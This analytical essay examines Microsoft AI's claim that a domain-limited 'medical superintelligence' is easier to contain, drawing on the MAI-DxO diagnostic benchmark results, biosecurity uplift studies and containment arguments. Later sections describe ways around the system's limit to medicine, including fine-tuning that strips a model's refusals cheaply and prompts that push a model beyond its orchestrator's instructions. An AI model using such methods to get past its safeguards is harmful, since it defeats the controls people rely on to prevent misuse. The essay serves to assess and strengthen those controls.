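# Medical superintelligence as a test of domain-limited AI, and its overlap with biosecurity

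## What Microsoft claims for medical AI, and how to state it so that it can be tested

Medical superintelligence is Microsoft AI's name for AI that outperforms the best human experts across diagnosis and clinical planning. Microsoft AI is the Microsoft division that makes the Copilot chatbot, and it has also been developing its own advanced models since late 2025. Its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, argues that medicine can have AI this capable without an autonomous, general-purpose system, and that a system limited to one field is easier to control. If he is right, medicine offers a model for getting most of the benefits of advanced AI while avoiding its worst dangers. One objection is that knowledge of how disease works overlaps with knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Another is that a diagnostic system that chooses its own questions and tests already acts autonomously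 on a small scale.

Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, now owned by Google, and later the start-up Inflection AI. He joined Microsoft in March 2024. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI then barred it from doing its own research on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as a person at most cognitive tasks, and capped the size of the models it could train. A renegotiated agreement lifted the research ban. On 6 November 2025, Suleyman announced a new MAI Superintelligence Team and published an essay explaining its purpose.

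Suleyman told Bloomberg (2025) in December that the industry uses "superintelligence" to mean a system that can learn any new task and outperform all humans combined at everything. By that definition, a purely medical superintelligence is a contradiction in terms. Goldman and Kahn judged the label, for now, "better marketing than science".

### The argument of the essay

Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, starts from a problem that he thinks nobody has solved. A system with an open-ended ability to learn would keep improving past human level, so its makers would have to continuously contain it (secure and control it) and align it (make it care enough about humans not to harm them). Every other laboratory, start-up and government would have to do the same. He writes that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met has a reassuring answer.

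He then turns to a different kind of system, humanist superintelligence, by which he means very capable AI that people aim at specific problems and keep within limits, with restricted autonomy. Because he envisages it as a series of systems that each cover one domain, he concludes that it poses "less severe alignment or containment challenges". He does not explain why, but presumably he thinks a system skilled in only one field has fewer means of deceiving its operators, acquiring resources or improving itself.

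He uses medicine as evidence that the approach brings benefits. He offers three applications (an AI companion for everyone, medical superintelligence, and plentiful clean energy), but he cites results only for the medical one, which he describes as the kind of domain-specific system "we need more than anything". The results come from the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), a research system that asks questions, orders tests and makes diagnoses in simulated cases. It reached about 85% accuracy on difficult published cases. He draws the broad conclusion that humanity can have "almost all the benefits of AI, while avoiding the most extreme risks".

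MAI-DxO fits the containment argument less well than it seems to, because its medical focus lies in software that runs on top of general models. General models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are large, trained on broad data, and usable for many purposes. MAI-DxO is an orchestrator, which means it prompts one or more of these models in set roles and combines their outputs into decisions. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, write that the orchestrator "turns any language model into a virtual panel of clinicians". The underlying model may know a great deal about chemistry, programming and virology, and Suleyman's essay does not discuss how that affects the containment argument.

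A model that Microsoft and Mayo Clinic, the American hospital group, are building may fit the description better. *People are flooding AI chatbots with health questions* (Duffy, 2026) describes it as trained specifically on medical records, research and clinicians' expertise. That leaves open whether the training starts from scratch or from an existing general model. The difference matters because a general model with extra medical training may keep most of its earlier knowledge.

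### How strong the claim is, and when it should come true

Suleyman made his boldest statement about risk outside the essay. He said in Reuters' *Microsoft launches 'superintelligence' team targeting medical diagnosis to start* (2025) that he wanted specialist models with superhuman performance that pose "virtually no existential risk whatsoever", meaning almost no threat to humanity's survival or future. His examples were AI that solves battery storage or develops molecules, so he was not speaking of diagnosis in particular. Molecules are an awkward example, because designing biologically active ones is among the more obvious ways a specialist tool could help a weapons maker. His view of existential risk has also changed. He dismissed the subject two years earlier, according to the headline of Confino (2023) in Fortune, *AI's existential threat is a 'completely bonkers distraction'*, but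 in the essay he calls containment and alignment the urgent challenge of the century.

The essay is more cautious than the interview. Suleyman writes that humanist systems "tend towards the domain specific", which allows for exceptions. The first item on his list, an AI companion that helps everyone learn, act and be productive, is hardly confined to one domain. Near the end he writes of his "hope" that focus and limits on autonomy "can avoid some of the risks". Avoiding some of the risks is a much weaker claim than leaving virtually none, and anyone assessing a product needs to know which claim the developer is prepared to defend.

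Microsoft's statements about self-improvement are also in tension. According to the essay, nobody knows how to contain systems that constantly improve themselves. Yet on the day it appeared, Suleyman told Axios, in *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, that performance gains will come from recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI helps to make better AI, and that "we are also pursuing RSI, and we should". The positions are compatible if Microsoft uses self-improvement only under close supervision and releases only limited systems. But the safety of the medical product would then depend partly on how well Microsoft contains the process that produced it, and limiting the product to medicine does not make that process easier to contain.

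His forecasts are hard to score. He told Reuters that Microsoft had a "line of sight to medical superintelligence in the next two to three years", which suggests a date between late 2027 and late 2028, and he acknowledged that the work still needed breakthroughs. The essay predicts its arrival "in the next few years" and describes it as expert-level performance across the full range of diagnostics, together with strong planning and prediction in working clinics. This definition requires less than superhuman performance, but including working clinics makes it harder to meet than a test on simulated cases.

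His later forecasts range from cautious to optimistic. In June 2026, as Duffy reported, he expected it to take "many years" before the Mayo Clinic model would be accurate enough for high-stakes questions and consumer use. By October he expected major deployments of MAI-DxO in 2027, according to *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026), and Inc. Russia reported his forecast that health models would improve by an order of magnitude within 24 to 36 months. Microsoft has not specified which measure would improve or in what setting, so almost any outcome could pass for success. Accuracy that already exceeds 80% in simulation cannot rise tenfold, though the error rate could fall tenfold.

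### Biological misuse

Suleyman's essay does not discuss how someone might use medical AI to make weapons. He mentions "bad actors" once, beside "crazy garage tinkerers", where he worries about who else might build a superintelligence and fail to control it. Microsoft AI's later statement on health does not discuss this risk either. In *Our values in operation*, safety means clear citations, review by clinicians, phased release and certified management processes. These measures protect patients from bad advice but do not address users who want to hurt other people.

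The omission matters because so much biomedical knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it serves both beneficial purposes such as treatment and harmful ones such as weapons development. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, as saying that the information that goes into a bioweapon also goes into an antidote or a vaccine. She added that anyone who wants improvements in health has to expect the possibility of misuse. At least for biology, her view comes close to directly contradicting Suleyman's conclusion that a developer can separate the benefit from the worst risks by choosing the domain.

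He has since addressed biological weapons, though not in connection with medical AI. *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he signed an open letter to Congress in June 2026 alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, also signed. The letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), asks for a law requiring companies to check orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, verify their customers and keep records. The signatories write that AI systems now outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about technical laboratory procedures in the virologists' own specialities. They call the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed" but see a real possibility that AI will erode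 the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of reach.

The letter's remedy applies to the sale of DNA rather than the design of AI models, and the signatories mention neither medical AI nor limiting AI to one domain. So Suleyman has endorsed both the claim that systems confined to one domain are easier to keep safe and the claim that AI with deep biological knowledge may help more people obtain weapons, but nobody at Microsoft appears to have considered the two together.

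Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with the AI than with the other resources available to them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a February 2026 paper by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues quoted in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, tested whether novices perform better with language models than with internet resources alone. On the paper's tasks, novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They worked at a computer, so the result doesn't show what they could do in a laboratory. A model can score very well on a biology examination and still provide little uplift if the person asking could have found the same information in a textbook or could not carry out the laboratory work anyway.

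### Two risks under one word

"Safe" in this debate covers two separate risks. The first is misuse, where a person intends harm and the system helps because its safeguards are weak or the request looks innocent. The second is loss of control, where the system pursues something its operators do not want and they cannot stop it. Suleyman's argument is nearly all about loss of control. Narrow skills and restricted autonomy plausibly reduce that risk, but they do much less to prevent misuse, since a system with no autonomy can still answer a dangerous question.

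Specialising a model in one field does not prevent misuse if the field itself is hazardous. Hindustan Times describes work at Stanford University and the Arc Institute with the genome language models Evo 1 and Evo 2. Sixteen of the genomes they generated became working bacteriophages, viruses that infect and kill bacteria. These phages attacked E. coli and are no threat to people, and phages may well prove useful in medicine. Such a model is about as specialised as a model can be, and it is difficult to imagine it escaping its operators' control, but it can still write functioning viruses. The same article notes that a relatively lightweight model, further trained on good biological data, could design toxins.

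Suleyman's remark about existential risk is at least arguable for a specialist system if he meant only machines that escape control. But he offered no evidence about misuse, which the claim needs if it also covers a pandemic that someone engineers with AI's help.

### Three statements that evidence can settle

The essay mixes forecasts, design aims and hopes, which makes it difficult to refute and equally difficult to confirm. What it needs to be true comes down to three statements:

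1. The benefit of medical AI is large and needs no general agent.
2. The system lacks dangerous ability outside clinical care.
3. The system does not act autonomously.

An agent is a system that chooses actions over several steps in pursuit of a goal and adjusts to the results, and a general agent can do this across many fields. The statement about benefit therefore contains two claims that need different evidence, one about the size of the benefit and one that generality is unnecessary. The best support for the first would be trials in which real patients do better when clinicians have the system than when they have only their usual colleagues and reference works. If the advantage seen in simulation disappeared in real clinical use, that would count heavily against the claim. Supporting the second would require showing that a model with only medical abilities performs about as well as an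 orchestrator on top of a general model. A result that depends on the quality of the general model is evidence against this claim, and Inc. Russia reports that the underlying model supplies most of MAI-DxO's gain. A hospital could have good reason to welcome such a system, but it would be poor evidence that the benefits come without general AI.

Clinical validation does not ordinarily test for dangerous ability, so the statement needs separate tests. It would be supported if evaluators switched off the safeguards, tried hard to draw out hazardous knowledge, including by further training, and still found no meaningful uplift towards a biological weapon. Expert-level answers about work with dangerous pathogens would count against it, as would measured uplift among novices. Refusals are weak evidence either way, because a model may decline to answer a question that it could answer. Uplift measured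 against other chatbots can also mislead. If they already give the same help, a medical system may add little uplift and still have a great deal of dangerous ability, which is what the statement concerns. Somebody also has to define "outside clinical care" before testing starts, because infectious disease is part of medicine and some of the hazardous knowledge may fall within clinical care.

The strong form of the statement about autonomy already looks false. King and Nori describe sequential diagnosis, in which a clinician or a model starts with the patient's first complaint and chooses each question or test based on earlier answers. Software that does this by itself until it settles on a diagnosis is by definition an agent, within a single case. A claim of limited authority may still be true, where authority means what the system may put into effect without a human approving it first. In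 the benchmark, test orders cost virtual money and no real tests are performed. The claim would be supported by logs showing that a clinician decided on each order before anyone carried it out, and by permissions that keep the software out of every other hospital system. Allowing the software to place orders directly would refute the claim, and clinicians approving orders without looking at them would badly weaken it. Suleyman promises "real restrictions on autonomy", which is a matter of degree, so a developer who relies on the phrase should be able to list the restrictions.

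A hospital buying the product can check some of this by inspecting permissions and logs itself and by taking part in a trial. To find out what knowledge of weapons the underlying model contains, it has to rely on the model's developer, which may not be the firm selling the medical product, or on outside evaluators with deep access.

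## What the diagnostic system delivers, and whether the benefit needs a general agent

Nearly all the evidence for MAI-DxO comes from the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench), a simulation that Microsoft AI built itself. *Science* published the results on 22 October 2026. Antipov (2026) reports in *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов*, a Russian news report, that on 304 difficult cases MAI-DxO reached the correct diagnosis 83.2% of the time, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians who could consult reference works and the internet. How much that gap means for patients depends on how the simulation works and which doctors took part.

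### How SDBench works

Earlier tests of medical AI mostly used multiple-choice questions or gave the model the whole case at once. Dominic King, who runs the health unit at Microsoft AI, describes the problem with this in Lapid's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*: "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." A model that does well with a complete summary may still ask the wrong questions, order every test available or stop looking too soon.

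The preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduced SDBench, which uses 304 consecutive cases that the New England Journal of Medicine published between 2017 and 2025. The journal chooses such cases because they are difficult and instructive. The diagnoses range from Covid-19 pneumonia to low blood sugar caused by a hormone-producing tumour in a newborn.

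Each case opens with two or three sentences about a patient. In one, a 29-year-old woman is in hospital with a sore throat and with swelling and bleeding around the tonsils, and antimicrobial drugs have not helped. The doctor or AI system under test can then ask about the patient's history or physical examination, order a test, or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case.

The answers come from a gatekeeper, a language model that has the full published case, including the diagnosis. It releases a finding only in response to a specific request, so the doctor has to order a complete blood count rather than "blood work". It does not interpret results or give hints.

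Both doctors and models often asked for tests that the real patient never had. In pilot runs, the gatekeeper replied that the result was not available, which revealed that they had departed from the real patient's workup. Nori and colleagues therefore had the gatekeeper invent a plausible result consistent with the rest of the case, without marking it as invented. They asked a panel of physicians to review 508 replies, some real and some invented. The panel flagged eight as potentially problematic and concluded that none had given the diagnosis away. *SDBench*, the project page by Nori, Daswani and colleagues for the Science paper, describes the same arrangement.

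A second language model, the judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one and scores it from one to five, with four or five counting as correct. A four means the core disease is right and anything missing would leave treatment largely unchanged. For the preprint, Microsoft's in-house physicians regraded 112 diagnoses, half from MAI-DxO and half from human doctors. They disagreed with the judge's scoring on five, and thought it was too strict in four of those. Marking errors are therefore very unlikely to explain a gap of 47 percentage points.

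SDBench also adds up the cost of each diagnosis. In the preprint, each round of questions costs $300, the assumed price of a visit, and each test costs what a large American health system listed for it in 2023. This penalises a system that orders every test, and one case shows why that is useful. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, used alone, treated antibiotic toxicity as a likely cause, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and gave a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO, running on the same model, asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

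### Accuracy and cost

For the Science paper the team ran MAI-DxO mainly on GPT-5, a later OpenAI model. Antipov reports these results for the 304 journal cases:

| Who diagnosed | Correct diagnoses | Average estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO, no budget limit | 83.2% | $5,431 |
| MAI-DxO, stricter budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |
| MAI-DxO, strictest budget reported | 79.6% | $1,303 |
| Generalist physicians | 36.1% with reference materials, 22.3% without | $4,725 |

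Microsoft says the tests MAI-DxO selected cost about one-half to one-third as much as those the physicians ordered, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. That is true only when the system has a budget. Without one, it spent about 15% more than the physicians. The highest accuracy and the savings therefore come from different settings, and a hospital would need to know which one it was using. The trade is still a good one, because on the strictest budget the system lost less than four percentage points of accuracy and spent little more than a quarter of what the physicians spent.

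Price is also a rough measure of a test's burden on the patient. Two procedures with the same price can differ greatly in pain, danger and delay, and Nori and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that a practical system would have to account for these.

The second set of cases, drawn from the records of emergency patients, is closer to ordinary hospital work. On 325 of these cases, MAI-DxO was right 80.3% of the time and physicians 46.8%. The gap is narrower than on the journal cases, mainly because the physicians did better.

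These patients were still a selected group. Their records came from a database of about 425,000 emergency stays at one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, between 2011 and 2019 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, *MIMIC-IV-ED*, 2023). Microsoft selected 488 records and set aside 163 of them for development, according to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026). Every patient had an identifiable complaint, a final diagnosis and a hospital admission, and Microsoft excluded those who went directly to intensive care. The sample therefore leaves out people whom the emergency department sent home with nothing seriously wrong, as well as some of the sickest patients.

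The reference diagnoses are also less certain than those in the journal. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the cases and corrected the recorded diagnosis in 13, or 18%. If the unreviewed records have a similar error rate, the reference diagnoses are wrong about as often as MAI-DxO appeared to be. In that case, some of its apparent mistakes may have been correct, and some of its apparently correct answers may have matched a hospital's mistake. This affects the comparison with physicians less than the 80.3% accuracy figure, since both were scored against the same diagnoses.

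### What changed between the preprint and the journal

People still cite the preprint's figures, including Suleyman, whose essay gives an accuracy of about 85%. Nori and colleagues reported 85.5% for MAI-DxO against 19.9% for physicians. They described the system as four times as accurate as physicians in its standard comparison, but the published ratio is 2.3 to one.

Most of that change comes from treating the doctors more fairly. For the preprint, the team barred 21 physicians from using search engines, language models or any other outside source, although doctors in practice look things up all the time. In the Science study, reference materials raised the physicians' score from 22.3% to 36.1%. The ban had a sensible purpose, though, because the published cases and their answers are online. The newer figure may overstate the doctors' ability if any of them found the original articles.

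On a like-for-like basis, the published system is slightly better than the preprint version, scoring 83.2% against 81.9% for a single panel without a budget limit. The older figure of 85.5% isn't comparable because it came from running several complete virtual panels on each case and having one more panel choose among their answers, at $7,184 a case.

The preprint also claimed a saving of about 20% over physicians, whose testing costs averaged $2,963. In the published study, physicians averaged $4,725. They had access to reference works in that study and may have investigated more thoroughly, or the team may have changed how it priced the tests. Either way, the dollar figures in the two versions are not directly comparable.

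The emergency cases are also new, and they partly answer a criticism Nori and colleagues had made of their own preprint, that rare teaching cases are weak evidence about everyday medicine. Nori and colleagues have now released the code too, and researchers can apply for the hospital records and license the journal cases, so outsiders can repeat the work. Until someone does, Microsoft is the only source for the results. Antipov notes that no independent replication exists yet and that all fifteen authors work for the company and own its shares. Suleyman and King are among the fifteen.

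### Whether the comparison is fair

The physicians who took this test were general practitioners, hospital generalists and emergency doctors, each working alone. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, relaying a TechCrunch report, points out that cases this hard usually go to specialists or a team. The test did not include the best human experts, whom a medical superintelligence would have to outperform.

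Nori and colleagues anticipated the objection. They write that medicine is too large for one person to master and that the newest models combine a generalist's range with a specialist's depth, so it would be unrealistic to expect any single doctor to match them on the full set of cases. They leave open whether such a system should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital. Their reasoning is persuasive, but it also explains why beating lone generalists is weak evidence that a system is superhuman. Nobody expects one doctor to solve these cases, so outscoring one shows only that the system is useful.

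How well AI performs relative to doctors depends on which doctors it is compared with. *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 83 studies that found generative AI correct 52.1% of the time, level with non-expert physicians and well below experts. These older studies tested weaker models, so they don't show that GPT-5 would do worse than a cardiologist on a heart case.

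The working conditions probably lowered the physicians' scores too. In the preprint, the best physician got 41% of cases right. The physicians spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case, typing into a chat window, and were told to complete as many cases as they could. Outside the study, a doctor with a puzzling patient can think about the case overnight, call a colleague or see how the illness develops over a week.

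SDBench leaves out much of what makes diagnosis hard. The gatekeeper reports examination findings and scan results in clinical language, so somebody else has already felt the abdomen and read the image. Real patients forget things, misunderstand questions and leave out whatever embarrasses them. Every patient in the journal set also has a disease, so a system that always suspected something serious would never be wrong to do so. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false positives. In general practice, where many symptoms turn out to be harmless, false positives would lead to needless biopsies and frightened patients.

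The invented test results may make the cases easier in a way that is hard to detect, because the gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis and writes results consistent with the case. Real laboratories sometimes return misleading results, and a doctor has to work out which one to disbelieve. Physicians and machines faced the same gatekeeper, so this probably inflates the accuracy of both more than it widens the gap between them.

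Memorising the test cases would help only the machine. Developers may have trained their models on some of the journal's cases, even though these are behind a paywall. To check for this, Nori and colleagues withheld the 56 most recent cases from the development team until the methods were final. Most of those cases appeared after the tested models' training data ended, and the AI systems did at least as well on them as on the rest. This is good evidence against memorisation in the models of mid-2025, but weaker evidence for later models, whose more recent training data may include more of the 56. Models are less likely to have memorised the emergency records, because researchers must complete training and sign an agreement to obtain them. MAI-DxO scored about 80% on those records too, so memorisation probably accounts for little of its lead.

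The benchmark does at least target a weakness that other researchers have found independently. According to a summary by M3 Global Research, which surveys doctors, a 2026 study by Rao and colleagues in JAMA Network Open found that models tended to settle on a diagnosis too early when several were still possible. Rao and colleagues concluded that the models were not ready to make clinical decisions on their own. Nori and colleagues saw the same fault in o3 when it worked alone. MAI-DxO's main contribution is a procedure that makes the model look for evidence against its first idea.

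### From a correct diagnosis to a healthier patient

A system can produce the right answer on its own and still fail to help the person using it. The clearest demonstration is a randomised trial at the University of Oxford, which Bean, Payne and colleagues published in Nature Medicine in 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 members of the British public ten written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while the control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

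When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and they did no better than the control group at this or at choosing the right level of care. Some users left out important details. The chatbots often mentioned the correct condition among several suggestions, but users did not reliably pick it out.

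All three models are old, and they mostly relied on users to volunteer information. MAI-DxO asks its own questions, which should help with missing details but would help less when a patient answers vaguely or does not believe the conclusion. Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with simulated ones, and the simulations failed to predict how badly real people would do. That finding is directly relevant to SDBench, where a language model answers every proper question accurately from the patient's file.

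The trial involved lay people, so it provides little evidence about physicians using the system as a second opinion, who know which symptoms matter and can judge its suggestions. Microsoft plans to compare MAI-DxO's conclusions with those of doctors treating real patients in Boston, but no result yet links the system to better health. The Science study did not measure treatment, the safety of the tests or what happened to patients afterwards.

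### How large the benefit could be

*Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker et al., 2023) estimated that misdiagnosis kills or permanently disables about 795,000 Americans a year, with a plausible range from 598,000 to just over a million. Preventing a tenth of that harm would spare roughly 80,000 people a year. A system that did this would be among the most valuable uses of AI so far, and it would not need to write software, run a company or conduct research.

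However, much of this harm comes from common, dangerous illnesses. In the same estimate, stroke, sepsis, pneumonia, blood clots in the veins and lung cancer account for nearly 40% of it. Skill with rare tumours of the newborn does little for these patients, so the emergency results, though less dramatic, are better evidence of the likely benefit than the journal results. A stroke patient also needs the right diagnosis within hours, and SDBench counts the cost of tests but does not penalise delay.

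Access is the other half of the argument. The study compared MAI-DxO with generalists working alone, an otherwise weak comparison that is reasonable for the many people who have no specialist to go to. Their realistic alternative to the system is such a generalist, or nobody. Nori and colleagues put the cost of running the model at about 15 cents a case, and they expect it to be most valuable in remote and poorly equipped places. Such places may lack the scanners and laboratories needed for the tests the system tends to order, and the simulation assumes that every test is available. The low-budget results are encouraging on this point, although even cheap tests help only where someone can perform them.

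So the evidence makes a large benefit plausible, particularly where specialists are scarce.

### Does the benefit need a general agent?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects the largest medical gains to come from the kind of general agent that Suleyman thinks medicine can do without. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicts that powerful AI could fit the next fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He expects this to come from a virtual biologist that designs experiments, directs people and robots in carrying them out, and invents new methods, rather than from better analysis of existing data. It would have ability across many fields and work independently on tasks lasting days or weeks.

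Amodei reasons that a fairly small number of broadly useful discoveries, such as CRISPR gene editing, drive much of the progress in biology. Talented people make these discoveries, often by connecting things that others had overlooked, so he argues that much more talent should produce them faster. He accepts that cells take time to grow and clinical trials take years, so he predicts a tenfold acceleration rather than a hundredfold one.

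If Amodei is even partly right, Suleyman's promise of almost all the benefits of AI without the general agent is doubtful. Diagnosis makes better use of the medicine that already exists. Someone with an untreatable brain disease gains little from an earlier or more accurate diagnosis, because they need a treatment that nobody has yet discovered. Even a perfect diagnostic system in every clinic would not deliver most of the benefits Amodei describes.

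Suleyman could reasonably reply that research does not have to be open-ended to be valuable. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, performs one task and pursues no goals of its own, and biologists around the world rely on it. A collection of such tools, directed by scientists, might deliver a large share of the research gains. But AlphaFold does not decide which protein matters or what to do once its shape is known, and Amodei argues that those decisions are the bottleneck. How much a general agent would add therefore depends on how much of the delay in medical research comes from a shortage of good scientific judgement rather than from slow experiments, trials and regulators.

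Neither Amodei nor Suleyman can settle this question with the existing evidence. Amodei's timetable is a forecast, and Suleyman has a simulation of a different kind of benefit. Both men's companies also have a commercial interest in the answer. Anthropic makes general models, and Inc. Russia reports that Microsoft already sells dictation and radiology tools for medicine and regards MAI-DxO as an extension of that business. The safest reading is that better diagnosis could bring a large benefit without a general agent, but that "almost all the benefits" is unsupported.

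Even the more modest claim needs qualifying, because a system can do without general agency and still depend on general knowledge. Nothing in MAI-DxO's results suggests that a diagnostic system needs open-ended goals or the freedom to act in other fields. But GPT-5 with a short prompt and no orchestrator already scored 78.9% on the journal cases, and the breadth that Nori and colleagues credit for such results may extend beyond medicine. A system is more likely to ask a patient in alcohol withdrawal about hand sanitiser if it knows that sanitiser contains alcohol, that hospitals keep it within reach and that a desperate person might drink it. Other diagnoses depend on knowing about a patient's job, travels, pets or cooking. A model trained only on medical texts would learn some of this from case reports, but Microsoft has not shown that such a model could match GPT-5.

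## Finding where the limit to medicine sits

MAI-DxO runs on a general model, so something other than a lack of knowledge must keep it to medicine. Developers can build such a limit in six places, some much easier to get past than others. To find which one a product uses, an assessor can give it a harmless task from another field, such as fixing a faulty computer program, then remove one restriction at a time, starting with the outermost. The limit is the restriction whose removal lets the system succeed.

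| Where the limit sits | What it prevents | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of access | Use by strangers, and open use for other purposes | A stolen login, a dishonest customer, new terms |
| Connected tools | Direct action outside medicine, such as running code or sending email | An administrator who connects another tool |
| The orchestrator's instructions | Drift into other subjects in normal use | A direct call to the model, an edit to the instructions, sometimes a persuasive message |
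| Fine-tuning | Off-topic answers, even without the orchestrator | A clever prompt or a little further training |
| Model weights | Skilled work outside the field, whatever the prompt | Substantial retraining by someone who can change the weights |
| Training data | Learning the unwanted material at all | Later training on that material, or a search tool that supplies it |

A trained model stores what it has learned in numbers called weights. A limit in the weights means the model lacks an ability, either because it never acquired it or because the developer managed to remove it. The most direct way to create such a limit is to leave material out of the training data.

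Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. It also changes the weights, but it usually teaches a model to decline a task without erasing the ability to do it. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) largely undid the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. Ordinary, harmless training data weakened the refusals too, though less. So a company that fine-tunes a general model for medicine may weaken the model's safeguards without meaning to.

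The protection a limit gives also depends on who is trying to get past it. A patient using the system cannot connect new tools or rewrite the orchestrator, but the hospital's software supplier can probably do both in an afternoon.

### The limit in MAI-DxO

Microsoft limited MAI-DxO to medicine through the orchestrator's instructions. Nori and colleagues report in their preprint that the system relies on prompting and does not update model weights. One general model plays five doctors. Dr Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and revises their probabilities after each finding. Dr Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that best distinguish between them, and Dr Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. Dr Stewardship objects to expensive tests that would add little, while Dr Checklist checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.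 After a debate, the panel must ask a question, order tests or commit to a diagnosis.

Restricting the output to these three actions limits what the system can do. In SDBench, every request goes to a gatekeeper that handles a single patient's file and could do nothing with a computer program or a laboratory protocol. But the restriction doesn't change the model's knowledge. Anyone with an OpenAI account can send GPT-5 a programming task without going through the orchestrator, and GPT-5 will do it. As a precaution, OpenAI also treats the reasoning version of GPT-5 as highly capable in biology.

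Punto Informatico reports that consenting patients in the planned Boston trial will interact with MAI-DxO during their normal care. This adds a possible route for misuse, because members of the public will be supplying text that reaches a general model. Limiting the model to three actions should still block most misuse, but it may not block all of it. One of those actions is asking a question in free text, and a determined user might persuade the model to write something other than a question.

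King and Nori claim that orchestration improves safety and makes a system easier to audit. The auditing claim is reasonable, since a panel that debates in writing leaves a record a hospital can search. The record helps the hospital notice misuse afterwards, but it does not confine the model to medicine.

Nori and colleagues also count it as a strength that the orchestrator works with any developer's model, which spares hospitals from keeping up with each new version. This is a drawback for containment because Microsoft can put a stronger model behind the same five doctors, and the system's ability outside medicine will grow while its instructions stay the same. A hospital therefore has to repeat its assessment whenever the underlying model changes.

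### How much of the skill comes from the general model

Microsoft tested each general model alone with a short prompt and again inside MAI-DxO. Punto Informatico and Inc. Russia report the same results for the difficult journal cases, and UA.News, citing TechCrunch, reports the same for GPT-5 and Gemini. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Underlying model | Alone | With MAI-DxO | Gain in percentage points | Share of errors removed |
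|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | 83.2% | 4.3 | About a fifth |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | Almost 87% | About 15 | Just over half |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | Almost 69% | About 22 | About two-fifths |

The GPT-5 results are the best evidence that most of the competence comes from the general model. GPT-5 alone scored 42.8 points higher than the physicians who had reference works, about nine-tenths of MAI-DxO's lead over them. The choice of model also made more difference than the orchestrator. GPT-5 alone scored 32.5 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, and about ten points higher than Gemini with the orchestrator.

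The nine-tenths figure does not hold for every model. By the same calculation, GPT-5.5 alone accounts for about seven-tenths of its lead over the physicians, and Gemini alone for less than a third. An orchestrator that adds 15 points to one of the best available models is useful. KultureGeek's *MAI-DxO* reports that Microsoft's team kept the same orchestration method for the newer models, so the gain did not come from redesigning the system.

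Surprisingly, GPT-5.5 alone did worse than the older GPT-5. This is probably because it investigates less well from a short prompt, not because it has less medical knowledge. Nori and colleagues suggested in the preprint that training for general use leaves models with habits that do not suit diagnosis, and that the panel may override them. If so, the orchestrator is drawing out ability that the model already has. The published scores cannot confirm this, but it is consistent with the orchestrator's design, which provides a way of working and very little medical knowledge. Even the 15 points it added to GPT-5.5 therefore depend on the general model's knowledge, which matters more for assessing containment than how credit is divided between the two.

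The preprint shows a similar pattern with older models. Orchestration raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on average, but OpenAI's o3 improved only from 78.6% to 81.9%, which could be due to chance. Orchestration did lower o3's estimated cost per case, from $7,850 to $4,735. GPT-5's fell by about $3,000, from $8,400.

The orchestrator made little difference on the emergency cases. GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without it, at similar cost, and GPT-5 gained very little. A Microsoft spokesperson said that gains naturally shrink as models approach the highest possible accuracy, according to Infobae's *Microsoft afirma que su IA diagnosticó casos médicos complejos más del doble* (2026). This is plausible for the emergency records, given how many of their reference diagnoses may be wrong. It does not explain GPT-5's small gain on the journal cases, because GPT-5.5 reached almost 87% there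 with the same orchestrator, which shows that GPT-5's 83.2% was not the ceiling.

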